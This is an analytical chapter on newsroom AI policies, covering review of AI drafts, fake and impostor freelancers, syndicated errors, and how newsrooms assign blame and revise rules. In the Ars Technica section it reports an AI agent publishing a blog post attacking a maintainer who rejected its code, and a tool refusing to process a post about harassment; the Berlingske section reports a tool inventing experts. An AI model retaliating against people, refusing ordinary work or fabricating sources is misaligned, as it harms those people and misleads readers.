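Journalists also make mistakes without AI. In a 2005 study of 14 American newspapers, the journalism researcher Scott Maier asked people who had appeared in local news and feature stories to check them, and they reported errors in 61 percent. CNET's 53 percent looks less alarming beside that figure, but the two are not directly comparable, because Maier counted anything a source considered wrong, including matters of emphasis, while CNET counted only what it chose to correct. The useful comparison is between the error rates of reviewed AI copy and edited human copy, which a list of AI failures does not provide.

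Reporters make mistakes too, but they usually know which parts of a story they are unsure of and can warn the editor. A model's draft sounds equally confident throughout, so the reviewer cannot tell from the wording which parts to check.

Better tools would strengthen the case for human review. The German news agency dpa considers AI unsuitable for the final verification of facts but believes some tools can make information easier and faster to assess. A tool that displayed each sentence of a draft beside its source passage might cut the time needed to check a fact from one minute to 15 seconds. Checking ten facts would then take two and a half minutes, which would leave time for a real source check even at the pace at Quartz.

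How well a reviewer can check a claim depends largely on whether the tool shows the source or only describes it. In a 2023 experiment by Si and colleagues, 80 online workers judged whether claims were true. Those who read a language model's explanation worked faster than those who read search results and were about as accurate overall, but they tended to believe the explanation when it was wrong. The European Broadcasting Union's test of AI assistants showed that links can mislead too, so a reviewer has to open the link and read the passage.

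Newsrooms would also like AI to do some of the checking. Axios has a tool called Axiomizer that suggests improvements to reporters' copy before it reaches an editor. Eileen O'Reilly, the company's head of standards, told CJR that the tool can't yet check facts because in tests it misses some errors and flags some correct statements as wrong. The false alarms matter too, because editors who keep investigating them will eventually start to ignore the warnings. O'Reilly thinks a good fact-checking tool is getting much closer.

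The most convincing use of review reverses the arrangement at Quartz. The Investigative Journalism Foundation, a Canadian non-profit, used AI in an investigation of 40,000 inspection reports from an energy regulator. Its chief executive, Zane Schwartz, told Patterson and Tailleur that "we can manually verify everything with humans". The AI searches more documents than reporters have time to read, and the journalists check the findings they intend to publish. They may lose part of a story if the AI misses a document, but a false lead does no harm if someone checks it against the report before publication. Review is practical here because the AI reduces how much people have to check.

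A newsroom could test its review process by planting errors, such as wrong numbers, misattributed statements and invented quotations, in a mix of human and AI drafts. Some editors would review the drafts as usual, while others would have to open the source for every quotation or would use a tool that displays it. The newsroom would record what each group caught and how long it took, and remove the remaining errors before publication. With 100 planted errors, a measured catch rate of 80 percent would be accurate to within about 8 percentage points, which is enough to reveal a large difference between methods.

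The recorded time should include drafting, so that the newsroom can see whether using AI and checking its work properly is quicker than having a reporter write the story. If editors catch as many errors in AI drafts as in human ones and the total time falls, the defenders of review are right. If they catch as many but the extra checking takes longer than the tool saved, review works but the business case for AI drafting fails. The worst result would be that editors missed many errors but felt sure they had checked everything, because the newsroom would then have no reason to slow down.

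## Freelancers, syndicated content and fake authors

A newsroom can train and test its own editors, but much of what it publishes comes from people it does not employ. Freelancers write features and reviews, politicians and academics write opinion columns, and outside companies supply supplements and product reviews. A policy written for staff may never reach these contributors. Crikey, for example, removed Jo Tarnawsky's articles for breaking guidelines it had not sent her.

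Even when outside contributors have read a newsroom's AI rules, its editors don't see how they work. Staff reporters use tools their employer has approved, have colleagues who know how they work, and could lose a salary. An editor who commissions a stranger usually sees only some emails and a finished text. Since late 2025, the science magazine Undark has required would-be contributors to tick a box confirming that they have read its AI policy, which bars text that AI has written or line-edited, even in pitches. Its editor, Tom Zeller Jr., writes in Columbia Journalism Review's *Fake Caroline* (2026) that the box "hasn't mattered".

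### The summer reading list

In May 2025 the Chicago Sun-Times and the Philadelphia Inquirer published a summer reading list that included books that do not exist. The list was part of the Heat Index, a supplement that Hearst-owned King Features had sold to a "handful" of American publishers. Such syndicated content, made by one company and sold to many outlets, lets a paper fill pages without assigning its own reporters. Marco Buscaglia, a freelancer, had made the list with an AI agent without telling King Features. The statements Tobitt collected afterwards give a fairly clear picture of each company's rules and checks.

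| Company | Rule on AI | Check before publication | Change afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| King Features | A strict ban on creating content with AI, which covered freelancers | None mentioned | Ended its relationship with Buscaglia |
| Chicago Sun-Times | None mentioned for supplements | No review by its editorial team | Licensed material must meet its editorial standards and carry a label identifying it |
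| Philadelphia Inquirer | Internal policies against AI-produced content | Not described | Began looking at ways to improve its vetting of supplements |

King Features had a clear rule but no check on whether it was followed, so it relied on Buscaglia's honesty. The newspapers relied on King Features. Anyone at the three companies could have exposed the list in minutes by searching a library catalogue for the titles, but each company could assume that someone else had checked.

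The most useful change the Sun-Times made was to extend its standards to pages it buys as well as pages it writes. The label is less important, because it would have told readers where the list came from, but the list would still have included books that don't exist. The new standard will have little effect unless someone reads the supplements before they go to print, and newspapers buy supplements partly to save that work.

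### Sports Illustrated and AdVon

Sports Illustrated had a similar failure in November 2023, when Futurism found product reviews on its website by writers with false names and AI-generated portraits. One portrait was listed on a website that sells such images. The magazine's publisher, Arena Group, said it had licensed the reviews from AdVon Commerce. AdVon assured Arena that people had written and edited all of them, and that its staff used software to detect plagiarism and AI text. AdVon had given some writers pen names, supposedly to protect their privacy. But two people told Futurism that AI had produced content. Arena removed the reviews and ended the partnership.

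AdVon formally had both a rule and a check, but it checked its own work, and Arena had no evidence of the result beyond AdVon's statement. Before publishing the writers' biographies, one of which described a man who had "spent much of his life outdoors", Arena could have asked who the writers were.

A publisher's contract could require its supplier to identify the writers, disclose the tools they use, hand over drafts on request and pay for any corrections. The publisher would have some leverage to enforce these terms against companies like AdVon and King Features, which can be located and have other customers to lose, but almost none against a freelancer whose real name is unknown.

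### Invented and stolen identities

The byline Margaux Blanchard appeared in six American and British publications, according to TheWrap's *Publications Including Wired, Business Insider Take Down Apparently Fake Articles*. Press Gazette reported in August 2025 that the writer was probably invented, after the editor Jacob Furedi sent it a suspicious pitch. Most of the articles named people whose details Press Gazette could not verify. Wired had published one about weddings held in online spaces such as Minecraft, and removed it in May after an odd request for payment. It later admitted that the story had not been properly fact-checked or edited by a senior editor, as work by first-time contributors generally should be. Nobody has established who Blanchard was. A hoaxer using another pseudonym claimed responsibility, but Tobitt (2025), in *AI hoaxer, a fake X account and the case of Margaux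 Blanchard*, advises treating the claim with great scepticism.

Business Insider removed two Blanchard essays, then investigated its other contributors and removed more, for a total of 38. It cited concerns about the authors' identity or the truth of their stories, so the essays were not necessarily all written by AI. All 38 were first-person, and the investigation found no such problem in the site's news articles. Personal essays are an obvious target for this kind of fraud because often only the author can confirm what happened.

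An impostor can also pose as a real journalist. On 19 June 2026, the journal Science published a news story under the name of Caroline Williams, an established British science journalist who had not written it. The impostor used her past articles and dealt with editors and interviewees only by email. Cutts (2026), in *A scammer impersonated a science journalist. It worked*, recounts that some of those emails went to scientists Williams had known for years, and that Science paid for the story. Two quotations in the story came from other writers' articles. The impostor also pitched to Nature, where two experienced editors, one of whom knew Williams personally, became suspicious only after several rounds of emails. Science replaced the story with a statement on 16 September.

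Zeller reports that the story was nevertheless accurate, so an ordinary fact-check might well have passed it. The main victim was Williams, who told him she did not know how many editors now had her on a "do not touch" list. According to Cutts, Williams reported the identity theft to the British police, who closed the case very quickly.

A false identity can also serve a political purpose. "Daniel Robson" presented himself as an independent Canadian journalist specialising in extremism and crime. In September 2026 an editor at Türkiye Today asked Les Perreaux, editor-in-chief of the Canadian magazine Policy Options, to vouch for him. Perreaux realised he could not, and told The Canadian Press (*Byline or bot?*, 2026) that his "heart sank" when he heard Robson had refused a video call. The magazine says in a notice, *Daniel Robson* (2026), that it could not independently verify his identity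 or biography. Several other Canadian websites also removed his work, according to Kestler-D'Amours's *Canadian websites take down articles written by suspected fake, AI-generated persona* (2026). Türkiye Today's *Fake AI columnist dupes Canadian press to target Moroccan dissidents* (2026) describes a writer who worked by email and rarely phoned. Perreaux found signs of AI in Robson's material, but considers the deception more important and calls AI an "accelerant".

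Many fake freelancers probably just want the fee. Science pays around a dollar a word, Cutts notes. An editor at the London business paper City AM traced one fake freelancer to Nairobi. In the paper's *From fake AI journalism to very real lives*, the editor admits to some sympathy because the money goes so far there.

Checks on contributors can't prevent fake authors when the publisher invents them, as Ventures Media did in Belgium. In early 2026 the marketing agency Clickout Media, which had taken over The Escapist and two other gaming sites, replaced staff with AI writers that had fake portraits and biographies. We News, a site that says it is based in Hong Kong, does label its invented reporters as AI-generated. It publishes rewritten stories from CBC, the Montreal Gazette and others under the byline of a "Quebec correspondent".

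### How one byline leads to the next

Editors usually judge an unknown writer by a pitch and past articles. A pitch used to be reasonable evidence of ability, because someone who could not write well could not produce a good one. Nicholas Hune-Brown, executive editor of the Toronto magazine The Local, built his career on pitches and has long told journalism students that a great one can open doors. He now says in an interview with the magazine that there need not be "any link between the pitch and the person".

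Editors therefore rely more on a writer's past articles, but a fake writer can accumulate those too. According to Techdirt, Blanchard's articles made one another more credible. The first publication might be small and short of editors, while editors at the second see a published journalist and check less carefully. By the time the writer pitches a well-known magazine, they have a portfolio, and none of the editors may ever have spoken to them.

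Simple arithmetic helps the fake writer as well. Suppose that any one editor has an 80 percent chance of rejecting a fake. If a fake writer pitches to ten publications and the editors decide independently, the chance of getting into at least one is

1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.89

or 89 percent. Now suppose that the first editor to spot the fake warns the other nine. A writer who approaches them one at a time must then fool the very first editor, so the chance of any success falls to 20 percent. The 80 percent is invented, but the calculation shows how much editors lose by keeping their suspicions to themselves.

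Newsrooms often keep their discoveries of fake authors private. In April 2026 the Mississippi Free Press published a column on the gig economy by a writer who then sent an invoice under another name. Its opinion editor, Kevin Edwards, searched for the writer and found an editor at another publication who had already caught the same person. Wired removed its article under the Blanchard byline in May 2025, but Business Insider did not remove its essays under that byline until August.

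Two of the cases came to light because editors talked to each other. Türkiye Today asked Perreaux for a reference, and editors at several science magazines told Caroline Williams about emails sent in her name, which led her to post a warning that Science saw. A permanent shared blacklist would be riskier. An honest writer, such as Williams, could be listed by mistake and never learn why commissions had stopped. Asking a previous editor directly avoids most of this problem, provided that the editor says how well they know the writer. Perreaux's honest answer was far more useful than the fact that he had published Robson.

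### The New York Times's rules for freelancers

The most detailed published account of contributor rules concerns the New York Times, which emailed all its freelancers about AI on 12 May 2026. The email required submissions to be "the product of human creativity and craft", as quoted in Dupré's *New York Times Issues Stern Warning to Its Freelance Writers*. Freelancers may use AI for "high-level" brainstorming, but not to draft, edit, improve or rephrase their writing, according to Arab News' *NYT warns freelancers over AI use following string of accidents* (2026). The Times also refuses any material that has "been input into" generative AI tools.

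That last phrase is broad enough to bar a freelancer from pasting a finished draft into a chatbot to check its spelling, even if the writer ignored every suggestion. It might also cover an interview transcribed by AI software. Staff journalists, by contrast, may ask their approved tools for suggested edits, so a staff critic and a freelance critic on the same page could work under opposite rules.

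There is a reasonable case for treating freelancers and staff differently, because the Times can examine the tools it gives its staff but has no such control over a freelancer's laptop. But the false Poilievre quotation, which the paper had corrected earlier that month, came from its own Canada bureau chief. Columbia Journalism Review found the timing of the email "a bit strange" for that reason. A Times spokesperson said the email was unrelated to recent events.

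Editors at the Times missed passages borrowed from the Guardian in a January book review by the freelancer Alex Preston. A reader noticed them, and the Times added an editor's note in March. Preston said he had not used AI in his earlier reviews, and the Times found no problems in them. He had written under his own name, so an identity check would not have stopped the review, but comparing it with other published reviews might have.

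The rule is harder to apply to an essay in the paper's Modern Love column, whose author told Futurism that she had used chatbots to help conceptualise and edit it. The May email clearly forbids the editing, but some of the conceptualising could count as "high-level" brainstorming. A freelancer who wants to be safe will avoid the tools altogether. That makes very little difference to a confident native speaker of English, but a good reporter who writes in a second language could lose a commission.

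### Checking the writer, the text or the reporting

No single measure would have stopped all the main cases. The table gives a rough estimate of what each measure would have done if the publisher had used it before publication.

| Measure | Reading list | "Blanchard" | False Williams | "Robson" | Preston's review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contract clause or tick-box | Failed at King Features | Unlikely to help | Unlikely to help | Unlikely to help | Might have deterred him |
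| Video call or meeting | No help | Probably | Probably | Yes, since he refused a call | No help |
| AI detector | Possibly | Possibly | Probably | Possibly | Possibly |
| Checking sources and facts | Yes | Yes | Possibly, through the copied quotations | Unclear | Only by comparing reviews |

A video call takes little effort, and Robson's refusal of one exposed him, but agreeing to a call is weaker evidence that a writer is genuine. *AI Scam Story Pitches Newsrooms* (2026), from the Canadian site The Tyee, describes an editor who was almost certain that a series of pitches was not serious, yet the sender agreed to a call when asked. Checking whether the writer can discuss the story is more useful. Undark once pressed the writer of an elaborate pitch about a Vietnam War recruitment scheme until she agreed to speak. She turned out to be a young woman, perhaps even a child, who did not know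 the material in her own pitch and said she was in Pakistan.

Meeting contributors in person is harder to fake, but it suits a local paper far better than a magazine that wants stories from several continents. Even video calls exclude some honest reporters, who may have unreliable connections or may not want to show their faces to an unknown editor because their government punishes journalists. A Moroccan dissident who wanted to answer Robson's articles might have hesitated for fear of such punishment.

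Software can check more submissions than editors can check by phone. In September 2026 Press Gazette launched Made by Humans, which combines AI detectors for text, images, video and audio and can warn editors inside their publishing system. *Press Gazette launches newsroom tool to stop AI fakes before publication* (Ponsford, 2026) cites a survey of more than 200 publishers, editors and journalists, 64 percent of whom said their publication could not reliably check for unauthorised AI use. The finding is plausible, though Press Gazette has an interest in it because it is promoting the tool. Qwoted, a service that connects reporters with experts, uses a detector and identity checks. It has banned hundreds of public relations agencies, executives and supposed experts, according to *Journalist response platform plays 'whack-a-mole' against AI deluge of PR content* (Waugh, 2026).

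Even an accurate detector can only estimate whether AI wrote a text, not whether the author exists or the interviews took place. An invented story would pass if a person had typed it, and a true story might fail because its author had polished it with a chatbot. A warning from a detector is therefore a good reason to ask for the writer's notes, but it is not enough on its own to justify rejecting the writer.

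Much of this suspicion falls on new writers. In 2025 the Toronto magazine The Grind received more than 50 pitches for its food issue and gave some people without portfolios a chance, according to its *Catching Junk AI Stories*. It then had to delay the issue by a week because its editors strongly suspected that AI had written seven of the articles. One writer admitted that the people and places in an article about immigrant-run restaurants were "fictional composites". Brendan Maher, the features editor at Nature, told Zeller that he now has to be "mistrustful of anyone new who approaches me". The easiest response is to commission only familiar writers or people recommended by friends, which favors those who already have connections.

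Checking the reporting is fairer, because a beginner in a distant town can pass as easily as a veteran. An editor can ask any writer for a recording or for the contact details of two interviewees, then contact those people through an address the editor has found independently. This check also works. When Hune-Brown contacted people quoted in earlier articles by "Victoria Goldiee", a freelancer who had pitched to The Local, they denied having spoken to her. The Guardian and three other publications removed her work. At The Grind, some writers supplied fake phone numbers for their supposed sources.

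Half an hour of such checking adds little to the cost of a 1,000-word story at a dollar a word, but the added cost is noticeable for a small magazine that pays a tenth of that. Opinion columns and personal essays may have no interviewees to call, so editors do need to confirm who wrote them. It makes sense to do this only after accepting the pitch, so that newcomers are judged on their ideas and the editor has far fewer people to check.

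The same checks should apply to established writers. The impostor at Science posed as Williams, a journalist with a long record, so extra scrutiny of newcomers would not have caught the fraud. A message to the real Williams, at an address that did not come from the pitch, would have exposed it before publication.

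## Responsibility for failures and the revisions that follow

When an invented quotation or an impostor gets past the editors, a newsroom has to decide who is responsible. Most AI policies include a commitment to accountability, but the word covers three separate duties. Journalists are responsible for the words published under their names, an editor or committee is responsible for the rules, and the organisation answers to the public, usually through a correction or an editor's note.

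### Who answers for what

Policies are clearest about the journalist's responsibility. Laura Zelenko of Bloomberg told CJR that "every journalist is responsible for every word they publish". Poynter offers newsrooms a collective version: "Our journalists remain responsible for everything we produce and publish." This wording makes the newsroom as a whole responsible, but does not specify whether the reporter or the editor answers for a particular mistake.

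Responsibility for the rules usually belongs to a group. A task force of AI enthusiasts and sceptics drafts the guidelines at the Wall Street Journal. Reuters has a committee that tests its tools and a senior editor who must regularly review its guidance. Members of Bloomberg's AI Advisory Board act as "advocates and champions for technology" and also make sure that staff follow the editorial guidelines, two jobs that may conflict. Anika Collier Navaroli, who directs a centre for journalism ethics at Columbia University, advises newsrooms to rotate the members of such groups so that nobody gains too much power.

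An outsider can tell whom to hold responsible from only a few of these arrangements. Among the nine organisations, Reuters makes a senior editor responsible, CBC's Standards Office must approve the riskiest uses, and the BBC wants a senior editorial figure to be responsible for AI in independent productions. Sanctions are even rarer. AP can dismiss staff who breach its general code, and Bloomberg treats plagiarism as a firing offence, but both provisions cover misconduct in general. A Bloomberg reporter could not tell from that wording what would happen after publishing an invented quotation, because that is not plagiarism.

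Newsrooms differ in whom they blame in corrections and editor's notes. The New York Times blamed the reporter for the false Poilievre quotation and mentioned no penalty. Kevin Edwards, the opinion editor of the Mississippi Free Press, took the blame for the column by a fake author, writing that "the mistake was mine". In December 2026, The Washington Sun said that a number of recent stories had broken its ban on using AI to write or edit, according to Editor & Publisher's *Washington Sun removes, updates articles that improperly used AI*. It had removed some, cut "suspected AI-generated content" from others and taken unspecified steps to prevent a repeat. The Sun did not say in its statement who had broken the rule or how the stories had got past an editor.

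The public also needs a way to complain. In a column for the trade association America's Newspapers, a trainer who runs AI workshops found it troubling that few newsroom guidelines provided for audience feedback.

### The false quotations at Ars Technica

Ars Technica, a technology site owned by Condé Nast, already had a written AI rule when it published false quotations on 13 February 2026. The story was about Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain popular charting software. He had rejected a code change from what he identified as an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks with little supervision. A blog post attacking him then appeared under the agent's name. 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* recounts that Ars, quoting Shambaugh's blog about the incident, attributed words to him that he had never written.

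Benj Edwards, the site's senior AI reporter and co-author of the story, later explained how this happened. He was working from bed with a fever and wanted to add material from Shambaugh's new post to a draft. He tried an experimental tool, based on Anthropic's Claude Code, to extract verbatim passages for his outline, but it would not process the post because the post described harassment. Edwards pasted the text into ChatGPT to find out why, and ended up with a paraphrase of Shambaugh's words in his notes. He did not check the quotations against the blog before using them, though searching it for a single phrase would have exposed the error in seconds.

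Ars took the story down that Friday, according to 404 Media, while TheWrap's *Ars Technica Fires Reporter Over AI-Generated Quotes* dates the removal to two days later. Both accounts could be correct if the page disappeared on Friday and the editor's note replaced it on Sunday. In that case, readers who followed the link in between found an error message and no explanation.

In the note, editor-in-chief Ken Fisher apologised to readers and to Shambaugh, called the quotations "a serious failure of our standards" and said that a review of recent work had found no other problems. He wrote that Ars did not allow AI-generated material unless it was clearly labelled and included to demonstrate the technology, and that this rule "is not optional, and it was not followed here."

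Edwards read the rule more narrowly. He accepted full responsibility for the quotations but said that he and his co-author had written the text themselves, and that Ars staff had always respected the ban on AI-generated articles. Fisher applied the rule to any AI-generated material in a story, including quotations, while Edwards applied it to the article as a whole. Both readings are reasonable, and a reporter who shared Edwards's could use AI to collect quotations without thinking the rule applied.

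The site has since updated its guidelines. As Tobitt quotes them, staff may not use AI to "generate, extract, or summarise material that is then attributed to a named source". Reporters must draw such material directly from interviews, transcripts, published statements or documents.

| | Rule in force in February 2026 | Rule added afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| What it restricts | Publishing AI-generated material | Using AI on material that a story attributes to a named source |
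| When a reporter can break it | On publication | Once the story attributes the AI tool's output to someone |
| Exception | Labelled demonstrations | None in the quoted wording |
| Asking AI to pull quotations from a blog | Not clearly covered | Forbidden |
| Asking AI to summarise a politician's views | Not clearly covered | Forbidden, even for a paraphrase |

The new rule is better because it covers the stage at which the error occurred. It would also have prohibited the method that produced the Poilievre quotation. Its main drawback is for reporters working with long documents. A reporter who asks an AI tool to find the relevant page of a 400-page transcript, then reads the page and copies the quotation from it, has engaged directly with the source but may also have used AI to "extract" the material. Ars could solve this by explicitly allowing reporters to locate a passage with AI as long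 as they copy the words from the original.

Neither rule gives an editor anything to check, so the new rule still depends on the reporter's honesty and care. Requiring a link or page number beside every quotation in the draft would let someone else find a mistake.

On 27 February, Ars's creative director told readers that the review was complete and that "the appropriate internal steps have been taken". He promised a public guide to the site's use of AI and declined to discuss personnel. A day later, the site described Edwards in the past tense. Dupré confirmed the dismissal in *Ars Technica Fires Reporter After AI Controversy Involving Fabricated Quotes*. Neither Ars nor Condé Nast would comment on it.

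The story's second author, Kyle Orland, had no role in the error, according to Edwards. Orland said he always followed the AI rule "to the best of my knowledge at the time a story is published". Taken literally, the principle that journalists are responsible for every word under their name would make Orland answerable for quotations he had not collected. That would be fair only if co-authors routinely saw each other's sources.

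### Suspensions at Berlingske and Mediahuis

Berlingske suspended a reporter over a similar failure. The reporter's article, published in May 2026, was about whether Denmark could secure clean drinking water more cheaply by purifying it or by banning pesticide spraying. It quoted three experts. A journalist at a rival paper, Information, could not find two of them. The third existed, but he worked at a different university than the article said and had never spoken to Berlingske. The article also misquoted a report by the government's economic advisers. B.T.'s *Berlingske-ansat vender tilbage til arbejde efter opdigtede citater* (2026) prints both the original passage and the false version. The advisers had written that purification would have to be very cheap to be preferable to a ban, "despite uncertainty" in both estimates, and the false version left out that caveat.

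The reporter had used one of Berlingske's internal AI tools in breach of the paper's guidelines. Editor-in-chief Tom Jensen said it would be self-deception to deny that the case had harmed the paper's credibility (Aarli-Grøndalen, 2026, *Berlingske-journalist suspendert etter funn av oppdiktede sitater*). Berlingske hired an outside consultant to examine everything else the reporter had published that year, who found small errors in four articles, none connected with AI. On 26 June, Jensen announced that the paper had dealt with the personnel consequences and that the reporter could return (Greger, 2026, *Berlingske-journalist får komme tilbake på jobb*).

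Ars and Berlingske each found no similar errors in its reporter's other recent work, but only Ars dismissed the reporter. Berlingske's case was arguably more serious, because the article cited people who did not exist as well as words nobody had said. Employment law may explain part of the difference in outcome, and Ars may have expected more of an AI specialist. Still, a reporter at either site could not have predicted the penalty from its AI rule.

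Peter Vandermeersch edited the Dutch newspaper NRC for nine years and ran the Irish business of its owner, Mediahuis, before becoming the company's "Journalism and Society" fellow. In March 2026, NRC reported that 15 of the 53 posts in his newsletter contained quotations it could not verify. Seven of the people quoted confirmed they had not said the words, according to The Journal's *Mediahuis suspends senior journalist for using fabricated quotes produced by AI*. Mediahuis suspended Vandermeersch from the fellowship, and its chief executive, Gert Ysebaert, said the company had strict rules on diligence, human oversight and transparency.

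Vandermeersch had worked from summaries of reports that he produced with ChatGPT and other tools. In *I am admitting my mistake*, he conceded that he had made the error he had warned colleagues about, and that he should have presented the words as paraphrases. One of the people he misquoted rejects that defence in CJR's *Did I Really Say That?* (2026). Vandermeersch had attributed quotations to eight people supposedly featured in a CJR issue on the future of journalism, but none of them appeared in it. There was nothing to paraphrase, so presenting the words as paraphrases would still have given a false account of each person's views.

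He also admitted that by late 2025 he knew some of the quotations were false, but he left them uncorrected for months, until NRC investigated. The delay was worse than the original mistake, which even a careful person could make once if a summary misled them.

### Published standards at Brown Brothers Media

Brown Brothers Media, run by the brothers Justin, Lachlan and Brendan Brown, buys struggling news sites and fills them with AI-generated articles. It has acquired Space Daily, VegOut and Silicon Canals, among others, and said in 2025 that its network received more than 50 million page views a month. *How Three Brothers Built an AI Slop Empire* (Dupré and Christian, 2026) cites former insiders who said the company dismissed a large share of its writers in 2024 as it adopted generative AI.

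Justin Brown acknowledged that before May 2026 the sites had used bylines of people who did not exist, some with false credentials. "That was wrong," he told Futurism. In May, he said, the company stopped using those bylines, began removing or correcting old articles, and published editorial standards for the network and for each site. Under its stated policy, AI may help with research and drafting, human editors must review and approve every article, and named writers take responsibility for their work.

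As written, this policy resembles those of respectable newsrooms. In September, however, Futurism reported that the sites still seemed to be publishing fully AI-generated articles. The company had replaced false names with collective bylines such as "VegOut Editorial Team", which identified no one who could answer for an article. Some of these articles were personal essays, which a team cannot honestly write because they describe one person's experiences. Other articles carried the names of apparently real people, each credited with an implausible number of stories a week.

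Outside pressure had more effect. Much of the sites' traffic seemed to come from Google, which appeared to reduce their prominence after the investigation. *That Company That Buys Struggling News Sites* (Dupré and Christian, 2026) reports that the company had stopped publishing by 30 September, at least temporarily. Nobody has shown that Google's action caused the halt, but the timing fits that explanation much better than a sudden decision to follow standards the company had published four months earlier.

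### Whether managers escape punishment

Critics of newsroom AI often argue that individual journalists are punished while the managers who choose the tools and set the pace of work are not. A good deal of evidence supports this. Ars dismissed Benj Edwards, and Berlingske suspended its reporter. CJR notes that the Wisconsin State Journal dismissed a journalist whose story about a local development included a business, an owner and a quotation that AI had invented. The New York Times and King Features cut ties with freelancers. Tobitt's list covers nearly four years of such cases and includes no manager who lost a job over a tool or a workload.

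Some cases count against the claim. Mediahuis suspended Vandermeersch even though he had been a chief executive, but it did so for what he wrote, not for how he had managed anyone. Arena Group dismissed its chief executive in December 2023, two weeks after the scandal over fake product reviewers at Sports Illustrated, which it published at the time. The board said it wanted to improve efficiency and revenue and did not mention AI, so a connection to the scandal is plausible but unproven.

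Managers have also had AI projects paused. CNET paused its AI writing tool after the errors of January 2023. Gannett, an American newspaper chain, paused AI reports on high school sports at some of its papers that summer, according to PBS's *Sports Illustrated found publishing AI generated stories, photos and authors*. A pause affects the people who commissioned the tool more than the reporters who used it, though it is much milder than losing a job.

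Several editors have accepted blame without any announced penalty. Kevin Edwards did so in Mississippi, and Sophie Black admitted that Crikey should have sent Jo Tarnawsky its guidelines. After the Journal of the Law Society of Scotland removed an article that probably contained fabricated quotations, its editor, Joshua King, apologised and said he held himself to the same standards as contributors. These admissions matter because they identify a fault in the process that a newsroom can repair.

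The public record probably exaggerates the difference between the consequences for reporters and those for managers. Readers notice when a reporter's byline disappears from the site, but a manager may lose a bonus or a promotion over a bad tool without the public knowing. Fault is also easier to prove against the reporter, because checking a quotation is a basic duty and anyone can see that it was not done. Showing that a manager contributed to the failure requires evidence about staffing, deadlines, training and the design of the tool.

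There is little sign that managers at Ars caused the error, since Benj Edwards chose an experimental tool himself and said he should have taken a sick day. Berlingske's management bears more responsibility, because the paper had supplied the tool, which invented experts when it was given no article to summarise. A safer tool would have reported the missing article and stopped. The consultant's review covered the reporter's articles, but a complete investigation would also have tested the tool with the same empty request.

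At Brown Brothers Media the owners were mainly responsible, and no newsroom policy could have punished them. A policy can bind a middle manager, but only a board, a court, a regulator or a company such as Google can penalise an owner. The claim that managers escape consequences is therefore most convincing at the top of an organisation. Lower down, the cases show that newsrooms investigate reporters more readily than they investigate tools.

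CJR's misquoted contributor cites a broader version of the argument from the Irish Times columnist Fintan O'Toole, who suspected that Vandermeersch's enthusiasm came from his years as an executive, and that publishers explore "responsible" AI mainly to cut jobs. O'Toole was speculating about one man's motives, and Vandermeersch himself put it down to enthusiasm for the tools. But the point about incentives has some force, since a publisher that cuts staff because of AI has fewer people to check what the AI produces.

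Harsh penalties can make journalists less open about using AI. Vold and two colleagues argue in the opinion piece *KI-skam kan gjøre journalistikken mindre åpen* (2026) that journalists must be free to use AI to write and rework text, including whole paragraphs. They warn that measuring a journalist's independence by the number of AI-generated words will produce more shame and less openness. The warning is persuasive for minor help with wording but weaker for invented quotations, which harm someone outside the newsroom whether or not the reporter is open about using AI.

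A newsroom can reduce this drawback by punishing concealment more severely than error. A reporter who discovers a false quotation in their own published story should have a strong reason to tell an editor that day, but may stay silent if dismissal is the likely result. Berlingske's procedure is a good model because the paper removed the reporter from work, had an outsider check for a pattern and allowed a return when there was none. A reporter who had hidden the error for months, as Vandermeersch did, would have a much weaker case for coming back.

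### Why newsrooms revise their policies

Newsrooms usually revise their AI rules because of a scandal, a new product, a change in what the tools can do, or pressure from staff.

Scandals produce the most specific changes, as at Ars. They can also lead a newsroom to write its first policy. The Mississippi Free Press began work on a public AI policy and staff training after it discovered its fake columnist. Another organisation's scandal can have the same effect. At Wisconsin Watch, a non-profit newsroom, the dismissal at the Wisconsin State Journal increased interest in joining the committee that is now writing a policy. Matthew DeFour, its state bureau chief, believes his newsroom would have caught the error, but its reporters still wanted to know the rules.

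New products require new rules because existing ones may forbid or omit them. AP's translation project, for instance, came before its broader list of permitted uses. The Wall Street Journal is drafting guidelines for "vibe coding", in which journalists build software by describing what they want to an AI tool. A policy written for articles offers little guidance when a reporter builds a faulty database.

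Some newsrooms plan for changes in the technology. The Wall Street Journal aims to review its guidelines every six months or after a major technological shift. The Danish publisher Zetland relies on broad principles because its chief executive, Tav Klitgaard, thinks detailed rules become outdated too quickly. He also told CJR that he doubts anyone ever looks at the policy, which is a risk when principles are too general to settle a particular case. The Austin Chronicle, in Texas, describes its *AI Policy* as closer to a statement of purpose than a fixed list, partly because the tools change so fast.

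Staff can change a policy without a public dispute. At the Sahan Journal in Minnesota, two people drafted the guidelines after meeting department heads. They then showed the draft to all staff and held open office hours for objections before the final revision. At the Austin Chronicle, staff discussions showed that departments wanted different things. The distribution manager already used AI to plan delivery routes, a use that raises no question of journalistic accuracy, so the paper limited the policy to its editorial and production departments. Unions press for changes more formally, through bargaining and grievances.

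### Do scandals tighten the rules and products loosen them?

The cases with clear dates suggest, with some exceptions, that scandals make newsroom rules stricter, but they don't clearly show that product plans make them looser.

| Date | Scandal | Response | Effect on the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2023 | Errors in CNET's AI-drafted explainers | Paused the tool; made the AI notice more prominent | Tighter |
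| Summer 2023 | Errors in Gannett's AI sports reports | Paused the experiment at some papers | Tighter, at least for a time |
| May 2025 | False reading list in the Chicago Sun-Times | Extended its standards to licensed material | Tighter |
| February 2026 | False quotations at Ars Technica | Banned AI from handling attributed material | Tighter |
| May 2026 | Invented experts at Berlingske | Enforced the existing rules | No announced change |
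| July 2026 | Leftover AI text in Marie Claire Australia | Publisher said the use was permitted | No announced change |
| August 2026 | Druckenmiller's column in the Wall Street Journal | Opinion editor defended AI-assisted writing | Looser, or newly explicit |
| September 2026 | "Daniel Robson" in the Ottawa Citizen | Required new opinion writers to meet staff in person | Tighter |

Five of the eight scandals led to tighter rules or practice. The proportion means little, because these are well-known cases, not a random sample, and embarrassed outlets have good reason to announce stricter rules. The exceptions are more informative. Berlingske already banned what its reporter had done, so it needed better compliance more than a new ban, and Marie Claire's publisher saw no breach.

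The Wall Street Journal went furthest in the other direction when its opinion editor, Paul Gigot, defended the column and called AI "a fact of modern life". Dupré (2026), in *Top WSJ Editor Approves AI-Assisted Writing*, interpreted this as permission for opinion writers to use AI without telling readers. The Journal had not published AI guidelines for contributors, so Gigot may have relaxed a rule or described existing practice. Either way, contributors had more explicit freedom after the controversy than before it.

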